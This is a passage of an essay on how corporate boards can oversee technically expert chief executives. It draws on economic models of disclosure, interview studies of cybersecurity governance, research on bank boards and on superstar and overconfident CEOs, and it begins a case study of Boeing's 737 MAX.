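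A chief executive who sincerely thinks the directors are too nervous has as much reason to understate risk in a report as one who wants a bonus. In 2023, OpenAI's board said that Sam Altman had not been consistently candid in his communications with it, but a lack of candour can have either motive.

### Telling the board invites it to interfere

A chief executive who shares information also has to consider what the directors will do with it. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) models directors who both advise the chief executive and overrule him when they prefer a different project. They can't do either job well unless he tells them the company's real options. If he does, he gets better advice, but they become more likely to overrule him.

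The size of this effect depends on how far the board and the chief executive disagree. With a bias of 0.1, Adams and Ferreira's formulas imply that a board that knows the options is about four times as likely to take control as one that does not. A more independent board is also more likely to take control, because its directors find it easier to oppose the chief executive. If he values control highly enough, he tells the board nothing once its independence passes a certain level. Shareholders may then do better with a friendlier board because he tells it more, even though it intervenes less.

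Adams and Ferreira argue that a board may struggle to punish a chief executive for withholding information, because part-time directors may not know what information they need and the chief executive may have none to give. In Dye's model, the same doubt about whether a manager has information protects one who stays silent.

In the model, information asymmetry is the chance that only the chief executive knows the company's options. When that chance is high enough, shareholders do best with a board that the chief executive will share information with, even if it has to be less independent. This implies that a company run by a technical expert would have a better case for friendly directors than one run by a manager whose decisions the board can understand.

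The shareholders in Adams and Ferreira's model care only about the value of the company. If the product could injure strangers, a friendly board that hears of the danger and does nothing is not much better than one that never hears of it. Their alternative is to give advice and monitoring to separate bodies, as companies with two boards do in parts of Europe, so that the chief executive can confide in advisers without informing the people who might overrule him. That presumably works only if the advisers keep what they hear to themselves, but we would want them to report a serious danger.

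*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how a chief executive can come to make the board's decisions without any change in the rules. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. In one of its examples, a board chooses the option it prefers if it knows what the options are. Otherwise it approves whatever an informed management proposes, because it might pick something worse on its own.

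Suppose the directors work out the options for themselves 20% of the time, and the chief executive does so 50% of the time. He then has real authority in the 40% of cases where he is informed and they are not. If an expert who is informed 90% of the time replaces him, that figure rises to 72%. The board's legal powers and knowledge have not changed, but it now approves someone else's choice in almost three-quarters of cases.

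The board may be content to defer to a better-informed chief executive. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a better-informed manager finds good projects that nobody would otherwise have found, and the board gains as long as the two sides' preferences overlap. But in the main version of the model, they assume that the manager's favourite project always brings the board some benefit. This is reasonable for most business decisions but much less so for technology risk, where the chief executive's favourite project could kill people. If the assumption fails, a board that approves whatever it is shown can end up worse off than one that approves nothing.

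Aghion and Tirole also find that when a boss has the final say and a subordinate's aims differ sharply from the boss's, the subordinate may communicate less for fear of how the boss will use the information. When their aims are close enough, the boss's authority can encourage the subordinate to communicate. Giving the board more power over an expert can therefore make the expert either more or less forthcoming.

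### Would expert directors solve the problem?

An obvious response is to appoint directors who understand the technology. *Board Expertise and Executive Incentives* (Meng and Tian, 2020) models a chief executive who must evaluate a project, report on it to the board and, if the board approves, carry it out. The board makes its own assessment of the project after hearing the chief executive's.

Expert directors help at the first stage. The board pays the chief executive more when its assessment of a project agrees with the chief executive's, since agreement is a sign that the chief executive did the work. Directors who are better at judging projects can tell more clearly whether the chief executive was careful.

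But expert directors can also give the chief executive a reason to misreport. The board pays a bonus if the project succeeds, and the bonus has to be larger when success looks less likely, or the chief executive will not make the effort. A chief executive with a promising project may therefore want to make it look worse. Inexpert directors would then cancel the project, but directors who trust their own judgment over the chief executive's may go ahead and pay the larger bonus. Meng and Tian call this underreporting. Their model covers understating a good project, not hiding danger. The board can still get an honest report, but it sometimes has to pay the chief executive extra for it.

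Their results on whose opinion decides are more relevant to technology risk. If the directors' judgment is much less accurate than the chief executive's, the decision follows the chief executive's report alone. If the two are about equally accurate, the project goes ahead only when both assessments are favourable. If the directors are clearly more accurate, the decision follows their assessment. A technically expert chief executive therefore raises the accuracy directors need before their opinion counts, so directors who knew enough to stop an average manager might be unable to stop a distinguished scientist.

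In Meng and Tian's model, even expert directors depend on the chief executive. They need the chief executive's findings as a starting point, so their own assessment is worthless unless the chief executive has studied the project and reported honestly. Meng and Tian conclude that board expertise is most valuable to a company's owners in innovative industries, where evaluating projects matters most. The model does not include harm to people outside the company.

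### What widens the gap and what narrows it

In the worked example based on Dye's model, the gap between what the chief executive knows and what the board knows widens and then narrows as p rises. Measured by the difference between their average squared errors, the gap is widest when p is about two-thirds. A moderately expert chief executive can therefore have a larger advantage over the directors than either a complete layman or someone who knows almost everything.

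This assumes that the directors know how likely the chief executive is to have a test result. If they underestimate that probability, p, the chief executive's expertise becomes much more dangerous. Suppose p is 0.99, but the directors think it is 0.5 because they don't know that engineers run this kind of test routinely. When they hear nothing, they will assume a safety level of 0.41, so the chief executive can withhold any result below that. The chief executive then knowingly conceals a result 41% of the time, instead of the 9% expected if the directors knew p. When the directors hear nothing, the product's true safety averages about 0.21, roughly half of what they believe. A director without technical knowledge could easily make this mistake, and a technically expert chief executive has no reason to correct it.

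A chief executive can hide less when directors can find out what information exists, even if they cannot see it. Dye found in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that a company withholds less when investors are more likely to know whether it has received information. In the worked example, with p at 0.75, giving the directors an even chance of learning whether the chief executive has a result lowers the cut-off from 0.33 to about 0.23, and knowing concealment from 25% to 17%. The directors could learn whether a result exists from a list of the tests that the engineers had completed, without understanding the tests.

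Bad news from another source can also prompt a chief executive to disclose withheld information. In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, Jung and Kwon (1988) extended Dye's model to cover investors who learn bad news independently. Managers who had kept quiet may then reveal what they know to show that things are not as bad as investors fear, but this also shows that they had the information all along. If a chief executive answers an alarming rumour with a reassuring six-month-old test result that the board has not seen, the board learns that the result was left out of the last two quarterly briefings.

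Directors can go further and refuse to approve a release until they have seen the test result. The chief executive then gains nothing by staying silent, and will show any result good enough to show. But the company also has to wait whenever the chief executive really has no result, which happens with probability 1 − p. The rule would hold up half of all releases if p were 0.5, and a board might not stand by it for long, but it would hold up only one in a hundred if p were 0.99. It is therefore easiest to enforce against a chief executive who nearly always knows the result. The rule works only for results that directors can check, and it does not help them judge whether the chief executive chose the right test.

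## Can directors without technical knowledge tell what a report leaves out?

A board that refuses to approve a release until it has seen the test results still has to know which tests to ask for. Accounting rules set out what a company's financial statements must contain, so a missing figure is easy to see. Reports on the security of a computer network or the safety of an AI model are much less standardized, and a director who has never worked on either may not notice that something is missing.

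The closest study of this problem concerns cybersecurity, a technical risk that boards have had to oversee even though few directors understand it. For *Inexpert Supervision*, Lowry, Vance and Vance (2026) interviewed 20 company directors, five of whom had managed cybersecurity themselves, and 18 people who brief or advise boards: seven senior consultants and 11 security executives, most of them chief information security officers. For three of the directors, they could compare the director's account with that of a security executive who reported to the same board.

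Cybersecurity experts are rare on boards. Lowry and colleagues cite an analysis that found one on only 12% of S&P 500 boards. In 2020 they checked 1,000 companies themselves, picked at random from the Russell 3000 index of American shares. Only 14.7% disclosed a director with cybersecurity or related skills, while all 1,000 disclosed a financial expert.

Companies' own labels suggest more expertise. Shapira and Nili (2024), in *Specialist Directors*, counted 199 new directors with "cyber" expertise at S&P 500 companies between 2019 and 2022. But 12% of those companies is only about 60 boards, so the two counts must use very different standards. Companies typically send directors a list of skills and let them tick the ones they think apply. One member of a nomination committee, which picks candidates for the board, told Shapira and Nili that "everybody's checking every box". A board could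 easily believe it has a cyber expert when that director's only relevant experience is having run a company with a security department.

### What the non-experts missed

The non-expert directors in *Inexpert Supervision* took the risk seriously, attended briefings and training sessions, and asked questions, but most of the experts said those questions were superficial. Some were as vague as "How are we doing?", and others came up only because another company's breach had been in the news. Directors can take a good first question from a published list, and some did. One consultant said the second, third and fourth questions matter more, because asking them requires understanding the answer to the first.

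Non-expert directors also relied on security chiefs to teach them the basics, tell them what a good security programme looks like and advise them on how much risk was normal. One security chief gave the board a list of questions to ask at the briefing. Lowry and colleagues call this "circular governance", because the board ends up judging the executive on terms the executive has set. This need not be sinister, since somebody has to teach the directors and the security chief is the obvious person. But directors who learn the subject this way will tend to focus on what the security chief points out to them.

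Security chiefs sometimes direct the board's attention away from problems. One told Lowry and colleagues that a former boss, the chief information officer, had always wanted the department's performance shown to the board in the best possible light. The next chief information officer refused to show the board figures that made the company's security spending look inefficient. Lowry and colleagues also asked 33 other security chiefs what share of their peers filter board reports to make themselves or their superiors look better. The median answer was 40%. This is a very rough estimate, because only 2% of those invited replied and they were guessing about others, but all but one put the share above zero. Filtering reports for that reason comes close to concealment.

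The table shows how many people in each group answered yes to three questions, among those whose views Lowry and colleagues recorded.

| Question | Non-expert directors | Expert directors | Security executives and consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does expertise substantially affect the questions directors ask? | 3 of 13 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 13 |
| Is filtering by security chiefs a concern? | Fewer than half | 4 of 5 | 12 of 16 |
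| Does effective oversight require expertise? | 5 of 15 | 4 of 5 | 12 of 16 |

Most of the non-expert directors thought that general business experience, with help from consultants where necessary, was enough. One invited the company's security chief to join the interview and said that a cybersecurity expert on the board would not improve its oversight. The security chief disagreed, saying that an expert would make it more structured and thorough. Lowry and colleagues point out that threatening directors with lawsuits is unlikely to help much if they sincerely believe they are doing the job well. Such directors would probably hold more of the same briefings.

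At one company, a director who was also a working chief information officer had not spotted an omission in a report, but knew enough to distrust one that contained nothing alarming. The director suggested an independent review of the company's security. When the other directors asked what the worry was, the director replied, "I don't know what to be worried about if I don't know." The security chief later said that the company would not otherwise have had the review, and that it had forced the security team to measure its weaknesses properly. At another company, a non-expert director volunteered to meet the security executives every two months to go into the details. One of those executives described the meetings as three or four hours of training for the director.

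All of this is evidence about opinions. Nobody compared the briefings with the true state of the companies' systems, so we cannot tell how much the non-experts missed or the experts caught. Lowry and colleagues did not test this directly by giving both groups the same report with a known omission. The sample is also small, with only five expert directors, and was recruited through participants' recommendations.

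Self-interest could explain some of the disagreement. Experts like to think that expertise matters, and consultants make money by selling it. The security executives are more persuasive because an expert director makes their briefings harder, though some may have hoped for an ally in the board's budget discussions.

### Would an expert chief executive be harder to check?

Security chiefs have less power than chief executives. They usually rank at least two levels lower, and many struggle to get other executives to take them seriously. Earlier researchers had mostly blamed token oversight on powerful chief executives and their friendships with directors. Lowry and colleagues found that boards could hand control to a security chief who had neither that power nor those friendships, simply because that person knew the subject. A chief executive with the same knowledge, who also sets the agenda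 and decides who gets promoted, could presumably take control more easily.

The chief executive probably also has more reason than a security chief to hide bad news. One non-expert director argued that security chiefs have no reason to hide a bad audit, because they can use it to ask for more money. That argument has some force for a security chief but very little for a chief executive, who already controls the budget and may have to delay a product if the news is bad.

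People inside the company are also less likely to correct a flattering report to the board when it comes from the chief executive, because they would be contradicting their boss. If a security chief gives such a report, the chief executive or another manager may know better and say so.

On the other hand, a technically expert chief executive is harder for subordinates to mislead, and might have stopped the filtering that the security chiefs described. Directors may also be more alert to a chief executive's motives than to a security chief's. One of the non-experts compared security chiefs to internal auditors who have nothing to hide, but few directors would think a chief executive whose bonus depends on the product has nothing to hide.

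The problem is probably larger with an expert chief executive who wants to play down a risk, and smaller with one who wants the board to know about it. A non-expert board would struggle to tell which kind it had. One expert director said that, on cybersecurity, most boards can only judge whether the executives in front of them seem credible.

### Do companies with expert directors come to less harm?

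If expert directors notice more, their companies should suffer fewer disasters. This is well supported in accounting, where Lowry and colleagues list several studies that link financial expertise on the board to more reliable financial reports. There is much less evidence on technical expertise.

*Corporate Cybersecurity Governance*, an unsigned conference draft, covers 3,811 American public companies from 2010 to 2021, or 22,106 company-years. It counts directors with a degree related to information technology as experts. Companies with a larger share of these directors reported fewer phishing attacks, in which criminals trick employees into giving away information, and fewer breaches through wrongly configured systems or unauthorised access. The draft found no significant link between the share of expert directors and malware attacks or the total number of breaches. It suggests that expert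 directors do more to encourage vigilance among staff, which helps against trickery and carelessness, than to improve technical defences.

That explanation is reasonable, but it rests on very few cases. On average, only 0.1% of directors had such a degree. If a typical board has about ten members, only about one company-year in a hundred, or roughly 220 in all, had one of these experts. Phishing attacks happened in 0.3% of company-years, so we would expect fewer than one among those 220 even if the experts made no difference, and the same is true of the other two kinds of breach. Finding none would therefore be weak evidence that the directors had prevented any.

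Banks provide a better test because many of their directors are experts in finance. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, studied American banks around the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Before the crisis, banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk. There was weak evidence that these banks also performed better then, and strong evidence that they performed worse during the crisis.

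An earlier summary of the research, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2011), covers commercial banks from 2003 to 2008. Banks whose boards had more financial expertise entered the crisis with less capital to absorb losses. Banks larger than the median accounted for this result. A higher proportion of independent directors was associated with less risk.

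Minton and colleagues looked for signs that powerful chief executives who liked risk had chosen financial experts who would approve it, and found none. They suggest that the experts understood how shareholders profit from risk, since shareholders keep the gains and can lose no more than they invested. Or the experts may have been comfortable with complicated products that would have frightened other people. Minton and colleagues did not test either explanation.

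In *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015) found a similar pattern at 200 regional cooperative banks in Germany between 2004 and 2009. Banks took more risk when their supervisory boards had more financial expertise, but performed no better. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence among the entrepreneurs on those boards.

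Despite these findings, the experts may have understood the reports very well and liked what they saw. A director who can read an AI model's test results might likewise recognise a danger and still vote for release, because the danger falls on other people or because the director has seen worse. The comparison is limited, though, because a bank's business is taking risks with money, and its shareholders may reasonably want it to take more.

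Almandoz and Tilcsik, in *When experts become liabilities*, studied an outcome closer to disaster, whether a bank failed. They defined an expert as a director whose main professional experience was in banking. According to LSE Business Review's *Experts on corporate boards* (2016), they followed 1,307 American community banks from 1996 to 2012 and found no clear overall relationship between the share of bankers on the board and the chance of failure. But among banks facing a lot of uncertainty, those with more bankers on the board were more likely to fail. They counted a bank as facing uncertainty if it was growing fast, lending in unusual markets or competing hard with its neighbours. A frontier AI developer would at least be growing fast and competing hard.

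Almandoz and Tilcsik also drew on interviews with 73 bank chief executives, directors, regulators and consultants to work out why this happens. Experienced bankers had fixed habits and too much faith in their own judgment, and other directors were reluctant to challenge them. IESE's *Listen to the non-experts* (2016) adds that experts may hide gaps in their knowledge because everyone expects them to know the answer. Directors from other professions tended to want a fuller explanation before agreeing to a loan.

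### Should boards appoint technical experts?

Edwards (2019) argues in *Expert Directors* for appointing experts to boards because they need less time and work to become informed. Every director has to gather information, make sense of it and decide what to do, which takes time that part-time directors do not have. Someone who already knows the subject can skip much of that work. Edwards thinks this is most valuable when the company faces a risk that is hard to measure but could be catastrophic, and the other directors cannot tell whether management is handling it reasonably.

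Edwards gives Apple as an example of a board that recognised its own ignorance. When the company decided to open shops, its directors knew little about retail, so it brought in Mickey Drexler, then chief executive of the clothing chain Gap. Edwards also points to accounting, where fraud is hard to detect and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 pushed companies to put financial experts on their boards. He expected cybersecurity experts to follow. In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, proposed that companies disclose whether they had such an expert on their boards. But opponents outnumbered supporters by nearly two to one in letters to the Commission, according to Lowry and colleagues, and it dropped the requirement from its final rule the next year.

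Gesser and colleagues give several reasons for doubting that most boards need an AI expert. Few people both understand AI deeply and would make good directors of a public company. Those who qualify often have investments in AI companies or business ties to their suppliers. Once a board has a designated expert, the other directors may defer to that person and stop learning about the subject. Gesser and colleagues would still appoint a good candidate, but they say outside advisers can also fill gaps in a board's knowledge.

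They are writing about ordinary companies that use AI, and they say very few depend on it so heavily that they need an expert director. Frontier AI developers are plainly among those few, but they are also likely to face the worst shortage of candidates, because many of the people who could judge a new model's safety are employed by a competitor, own shares in one, or used to work for the company itself.

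Several board members whom Shapira and Nili interviewed raised the worry about deference without prompting, usually with a cybersecurity director as the example. Shapira and Nili also mention Enron, the energy company that collapsed after an accounting fraud. Its board included directors who knew a lot about finance, and one management professor thinks the others trusted them too much. We can't tell from these anecdotes and opinions how often an expert makes the rest of a board less careful.

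Shapira and Nili are less convinced by hiring outside advisers. Advisers leave when their contract ends, and the board may then forget about the problem, whereas a director who knows the subject can keep coming back to it. Confident managers are also unlikely to invite an outsider to prove them wrong. Expert directors in *Inexpert Supervision* also objected that a board without expertise may not know what to hire a consultant for, or whether the work was any good. Outside reviews can still be very useful if the board knows what it wants from them.

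Proudfoot and Madnick (2026) accept that boards lack expertise in cybersecurity, but advise them to concentrate on choosing and overseeing strong security executives instead of becoming technical experts. This advice is sensible for a board whose chief executive can help it judge the candidates, but it helps less when the chief executive is the expert, because the directors have already chosen that person and still need some way to check what they are told.

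Some directors think that not knowing the technology can be an advantage. One non-expert told Lowry and colleagues that people with the least technical knowledge sometimes have a better view of how a risk affects the whole business. Non-experts have a motive to believe this, but the bank interviews give it some support. A person who needs a full explanation makes the expert spell out assumptions that another expert would let pass. This helps only if the person can follow the explanation. A doctor on a bank's board can probably follow a loan proposal more easily than an account of how testers tried to break an AI model's safeguards.

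The studies of banks and of cybersecurity disagree less than they seem to. Most of the boards that Almandoz and Tilcsik studied already had at least two bankers among about ten directors, and the danger came from adding many more. Most boards have no cybersecurity expert. If a board of ten went from none to two, it would gain people who could question the chief executive's choice of tests and disagree with each other in front of the rest. Eight directors would still need the explanation in plain words.

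## Do boards defer too much to chief executives known for their expertise?

A chief executive who hides nothing can still lead a company into disaster by being wrong. Directors may catch the mistake in time if they ask for the reasoning, but they may not ask if they believe the chief executive knows best.

Some deference is sensible, because a board that regularly overruled a chief executive who understands the technology better than its directors do would make worse decisions. But directors can ask a chief executive for reasons without overruling them. If directors admire the chief executive too much to ask, a mistaken assumption may go unnoticed even though nobody has misled the board.

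### Superstar chief executives

In *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law*, Hamdani and Kastiel (2023) explain why even good directors might hesitate to challenge a chief executive. They call a chief executive a superstar if directors, investors and markets believe the person makes a unique contribution to the company's value. Even if mistaken, this belief gives the chief executive power over the board for as long as people hold it.

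Legal scholars used to blame weak oversight on directors who owed their seats to the chief executive. Hamdani and Kastiel argue that shareholders can now punish such directors, but that superstar chief executives still get their way. Directors who care only about the shareholders know that losing a superstar would hurt the company, and that annoying one might too. They also doubt their own judgment. If the chief executive proposes a large acquisition, they may approve it because they believe he has a rare ability to see its value. If he objects to a promising candidate for the board, they may drop the candidate to avoid a quarrel. Appointing more independent directors may not help, since they can also believe that the chief executive has rare abilities.

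Tesla, one of the main examples, told investors that it was "highly dependent" on Elon Musk. Musk's posts on Twitter led to a $20 million settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and a shareholder sued over the directors' failure to control him. Hamdani and Kastiel suggest that Tesla's dependence on Musk might explain that failure. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) reports that a Delaware judge used their term in January 2024 in a case about Musk's pay. She described many occasions when he had disregarded the board's oversight, and treated him as a controlling shareholder for the purposes of the pay award, although he owned far less than half of the company.

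Hamdani and Kastiel see two limits on a superstar chief executive's power. It lasts only while investors believe in the chief executive, and a board is unlikely to tolerate behaviour that costs the company more than the chief executive is worth to it. In discussing buyouts, they imagine a company worth $21 billion under its current chief executive and $20 billion under anyone else. Directors serving only its shareholders would tolerate anything expected to cost the company less than $1 billion.

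Neither limit works well for technology risk. If the chief executive insists on a product that will do an expected $5 billion of harm to the public, but the company will have to pay only $500 million of that, the shareholders would still do better by keeping the chief executive. Hamdani and Kastiel accept that shareholders are likely to tolerate misconduct that harms others without significantly reducing the company's value, and they think this helps to justify the Caremark duty. Investors may also keep trusting a chief executive until an accident happens. A product with a 5% chance of causing a disaster each year has about a 60% chance of going ten years without one, and during that time the chief executive's judgment will look excellent.

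The argument that boards defer too much relies on famous examples, without data on how often directors defer. Research that Hamdani and Kastiel review suggests that boards are sometimes right to believe a chief executive is valuable. The sudden death or illness of a chief executive does more damage in industries that depend heavily on skilled people. But shareholders tend to gain when an older, long-serving and entrenched chief executive suddenly leaves.

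A superstar chief executive does not need technical knowledge; Hamdani and Kastiel count the banker Jamie Dimon as one. They also mention that chief executives can make themselves harder to replace by having the company invest in assets that are worth more under them than under anyone else. A technically expert chief executive might do this unintentionally by building the product around a design that nobody else fully understands.

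### The case for founder control

Hamdani had earlier helped make the case for founder control. In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), Goshen and Hamdani argue that entrepreneurs want control so that they can pursue a plan that others cannot yet assess. They use "idiosyncratic vision" to mean a strategy that the entrepreneur genuinely believes will earn more than the market return. Part of it may rest on experience or intuition that outsiders cannot verify, so more monitoring or disclosure will not settle a disagreement about it. If early results disappoint, investors cannot tell whether the cause is a bad plan, a bad manager or bad luck, and they may give up too soon.

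The main example is Henry Ford. Investors controlled his first car company and wanted to start selling at once, while Ford wanted to perfect the design. They eventually shut the company down. At his second company, investors replaced him with Henry Leland, who renamed it Cadillac and successfully produced the car Ford had designed. Ford insisted on keeping control of the third, the Ford Motor Company, and it became one of the great successes of business history.

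Goshen and Hamdani say that Ford's story does not prove entrepreneurs are always right. His second company is even evidence against this, since it did well after the investors removed him. Founders who kept control and failed are also less likely to become examples in law reviews.

The argument is about financial returns. If the vision succeeds, the founder and the investors share the profits in proportion to their stakes, and the investors knew they were taking a risk. People injured by a faulty product did not agree to take one. A founder may deserve the chance to try a product without proving that it will sell, but should not get the same benefit of the doubt about its safety. In practice it is hard to limit this freedom to commercial decisions, because the votes that let a founder pursue a business plan over the objections of impatient investors also let the founder keep to a bad decision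 about safety.

Founders can keep control without owning most of the company by holding shares with extra votes. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) traces the growing use of these shares partly to Google's successful stock market listing in 2004. A founder who holds them can bear well under half of the company's losses, which weakens the safeguard that Fama and Jensen saw in owners risking their own money. Hamdani and Kastiel think founders get these shares by bargaining with investors who believe the company cannot succeed without them, rather than because investors like the arrangement. Even a large personal stake does not guarantee good judgment. Stockton Rush, who controlled the submersible company OceanGate, died in its vessel.

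### Narcissists in the chair

The way a board meeting runs can also discourage directors from pressing the chief executive. Christopher Tuggle and colleagues (2024) studied transcripts of board meetings, which researchers rarely get to see. Their study covers 88 American public companies and 197 chief executives, according to a summary by the Strategic Management Society. They used software to rate whether boards discussed risk-taking in positive or negative terms. They estimated each chief executive's narcissism from how prominent his photograph was in company reports, how often his name appeared and how much he earned compared with the company's other executives.

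Boards talked about risk-taking more positively under chief executives who scored higher for narcissism, according to *How narcissistic CEOs steer boardroom conversations toward risk-taking* (Dolan, 2024). The link was stronger when the chief executive also chaired the board, and boards with a more positive tone put more money into risky ventures. The Strategic Management Society describes how a chief executive who chairs the board can decide who speaks, bring in outside experts who favour a proposal, and hold the meeting somewhere warm in winter. Both accounts give the direction of the effects on boards' tone and spending, but not their size.

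The transcripts run from 1994 to 2015 and come from companies chosen from a pool of more than 1,900 because they had enough data, so they may not be typical. A bigger problem is that the measure of narcissism may partly reflect fame, since a superstar would probably have a large photograph, frequent mentions and high pay whether or not he was vain. A cheerful discussion can also mean that the proposal was good. "Risk" here means the chance that an investment fails, not the chance that a product hurts someone.

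A study described by INSEAD Knowledge found that narcissistic chief executives also try to choose new directors with personalities like their own, hoping for a friendly reception later. Independent directors may provide some protection. *The effect of misalignment of CEO risk tolerance and corporate governance structures* covers more than 8,000 company-years and uses software to infer personality from speech. It found that chief executives who chaired boards with more independent directors were less tolerant of risk. Perhaps independent boards let only cautious people serve as both chief executive and chair, but the study does not establish the reason for the link.

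### Overconfident chief executives and their boards

Overconfidence means overestimating one's own ability, control or chance of success. It fits the problem of the honest but mistaken expert better than narcissism does, because an overconfident chief executive can believe every reassurance he gives the board.

Kraft, Dickler and Withers, in *When Do Firms Benefit from Overconfident CEOs?* (2023), tested whether the right board can make good use of an overconfident chief executive. They examined 331 American high-technology companies from 1995 to 2006, or 1,612 company-years. They classed chief executives as overconfident if those executives had at least twice kept stock options that they could have cashed in at a large profit. The reasoning is that a cautious person whose job already depends on the company would sell, so one who waits must expect the share price to keep rising.

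Kraft and colleagues used as their outcome the share of a company's patents that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They call these patents breakthroughs. They counted a board as expert if its directors had sat on the boards of other companies, in a range of industries, while those companies produced breakthroughs. They counted a board as powerful if it had more outside directors, a chair other than the chief executive, and directors who had served longer and held more shares relative to the chief executive.

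On average, 3.9 of every 100 patents were breakthroughs, and overconfidence alone made no clear difference. But when an overconfident chief executive had an expert board, the estimate rose to 6.0, and when the board was both expert and powerful it rose to 8.3. With a board that was powerful but not expert, it fell to 1.0. Expertise made no clear difference on boards with little power. (Kraft and colleagues call the rise from 3.9 to 8.3 an increase of 128%, but it is 113%.)

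This is the best evidence here that a board can improve an overconfident chief executive's decisions, and that it needs both knowledge and the power to insist. But it is only indirect evidence about oversight of technology risk, because directors who have seen breakthroughs elsewhere may know nothing about the company's technology or its dangers. Kraft and colleagues think that expert directors both encourage bold projects and correct the chief executive's misjudgments, but the results don't show how much each contributes. At the banks that Minton and colleagues studied, expert directors were associated with more risk, so encouragement alone might explain much of the effect.

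Powerful boards without expertise also do poorly partly because the study measures breakthroughs. Kraft and colleagues suggest that these directors fear risks they do not understand and push the chief executive towards safer projects. That makes breakthroughs less likely but could prevent accidents, so a board that does badly in this study might still have a good safety record.

*Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* found that from 1993 to 2003, companies with overconfident chief executives had more volatile share returns. Volatility is a rough measure of danger, and only of danger to investors. The companies also obtained more patents and citations, but this advantage appeared only in innovative industries.

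### Are technical experts more overconfident?

Technical expertise could make chief executives overconfident or more humble, and no good study seems to have compared technically expert chief executives with others to find out which effect is stronger. A scientist whose unpopular idea turned out to be right may stop listening to critics, and Almandoz and Tilcsik found that experienced bankers on boards had too much faith in their own judgment. But engineers also spend years watching their designs fail tests, which should teach them some humility.

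The closest evidence concerns founders. *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?* (Lee, Hwang and Chen, 2017) found that founders running large American companies were more overconfident than hired chief executives. The study examined the tone of chief executives' tweets and statements on investor calls, their earnings forecasts, and when they cashed in their stock options. Many founders are technical experts, but many are not, and the study does not separate the two groups.

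Investors may also choose leaders for their confidence. Stanford professor Charles O'Reilly suggests in Stanford GSB's *How Narcissistic Leaders Destroy from Within* that venture capitalists would rather back someone with a grand vision than an "introverted engineer", though he says he has not researched this. If he is right, the technical experts who reach the top of start-ups may be unusually self-assured, even if most engineers are not.

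The usual measure of overconfidence, which is based on whether chief executives hold on to their stock options, could be particularly misleading for experts. A chief executive who understands the technology may keep his options because he correctly sees that the product will succeed, and the measure would class him as overconfident. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* compared the measure with detailed assessments of executives and found that it reflects lower ability as well as overconfidence. Kraft and colleagues tried a second measure, based on how newspapers described each chief executive. The two measures were barely correlated (0.09, where 1 would be perfect agreement), though the study's main results still held.

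Overconfidence may do the most harm when experts move outside their own field. AlphaGalileo's *Overconfident CEOs Are Less Likely to Delegate Responsibility* describes a study of mergers and acquisitions in which overconfident chief executives were 10–15% less likely than average to delegate. They were even less likely to delegate when buying a company in an industry new to them, where they presumably needed the most help.

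### Expertise, fame, founding and votes

Technical knowledge, fame, founder status and voting control often belong to the same person, which makes it hard to say what directors are deferring to. But some chief executives have only some of these. Dimon became famous at JPMorgan, which he did not found. Reed Hastings co-founded Netflix and held less than 2% of its shares, yet the company for years disregarded shareholders' calls for governance changes. Mark Zuckerberg had about 60% of Facebook's votes, and Hamdani and Kastiel leave him out of their theory because those votes would make him powerful even if nobody admired him. A hired engineer who runs an obscure manufacturer may have technical knowledge without fame, founder status or voting control.

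A fair test of whether expertise itself makes boards defer would compare little-known chief executives who have technical knowledge with equally little-known ones who lack it. Islam and Zein distinguished inventors from founders in their work on patents, but they did not study how directors behaved.

Each kind of deference needs a different response. Directors who cannot follow the technology need someone else who can. For directors who understand the danger but fear losing the chief executive, another expert will not help much, and they would do better to prepare a successor. In Hamdani and Kastiel's example, dismissing the chief executive would reduce the company's value from $21 billion to $20 billion. If the board had a deputy ready under whom the company would be worth $20.9 billion, the loss would be only $100 million, and a threat to dismiss the chief executive would be much easier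 to believe. Neither step helps much against a chief executive who holds a majority of the votes.

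## What happened at Boeing, OceanGate and Cruise?

Dennis Muilenburg, Stockton Rush and Kyle Vogt all had engineering backgrounds, and each ran a company whose product killed or badly injured people. Their power over their boards differed. Muilenburg was a hired manager at Boeing, a large public company. Rush founded OceanGate, a small private company that took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic. Vogt co-founded Cruise, which ran driverless taxis, but General Motors (GM) owned most of it. There is good evidence of what people inside each company knew, but less of what the directors knew, because only the Boeing case was mainly about the board.

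### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Muilenburg had degrees in aerospace engineering and in aeronautics and astronautics, and had worked for Boeing since 1985. He became chief executive in 2015 and chairman the next year. He understood aircraft well, but he had spent much of his career in the defence business and had not designed the 737 MAX.

The MAX, a new version of Boeing's best-selling airliner, had software called MCAS that could push the nose down without pilot input. It relied on a single sensor. On October 29, 2018, a faulty reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way on March 10, 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

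It is unclear how much Muilenburg knew about MCAS before the first crash, but he knew more soon afterwards. In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission found that when he approved a press release vouching for the aircraft's safety, an internal review had already identified the software as a continuing safety issue and Boeing had begun to redesign it. He paid $1 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The case concerned statements to investors, so the findings do not establish what he told the directors.

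In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled on whether a shareholder suit against Boeing's directors could go ahead. Her opinion describes a board with no system for learning about the safety of its aircraft. No committee was responsible for safety, and the audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk. The board set aside no regular time to discuss safety, no rule required managers to report on it, and employees had no way to get a safety complaint to the directors. Managers occasionally raised the subject, but what they told the board was either favourable or about business strategy.

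Little of this changed after the first crash. The directors held their first call about it 25 days later, on November 23, and attendance was optional. Muilenburg assured them that the MAX was safe. In February 2019, a month before the second crash, the board considered an internal investigation but decided to wait until the regulators had finished theirs.

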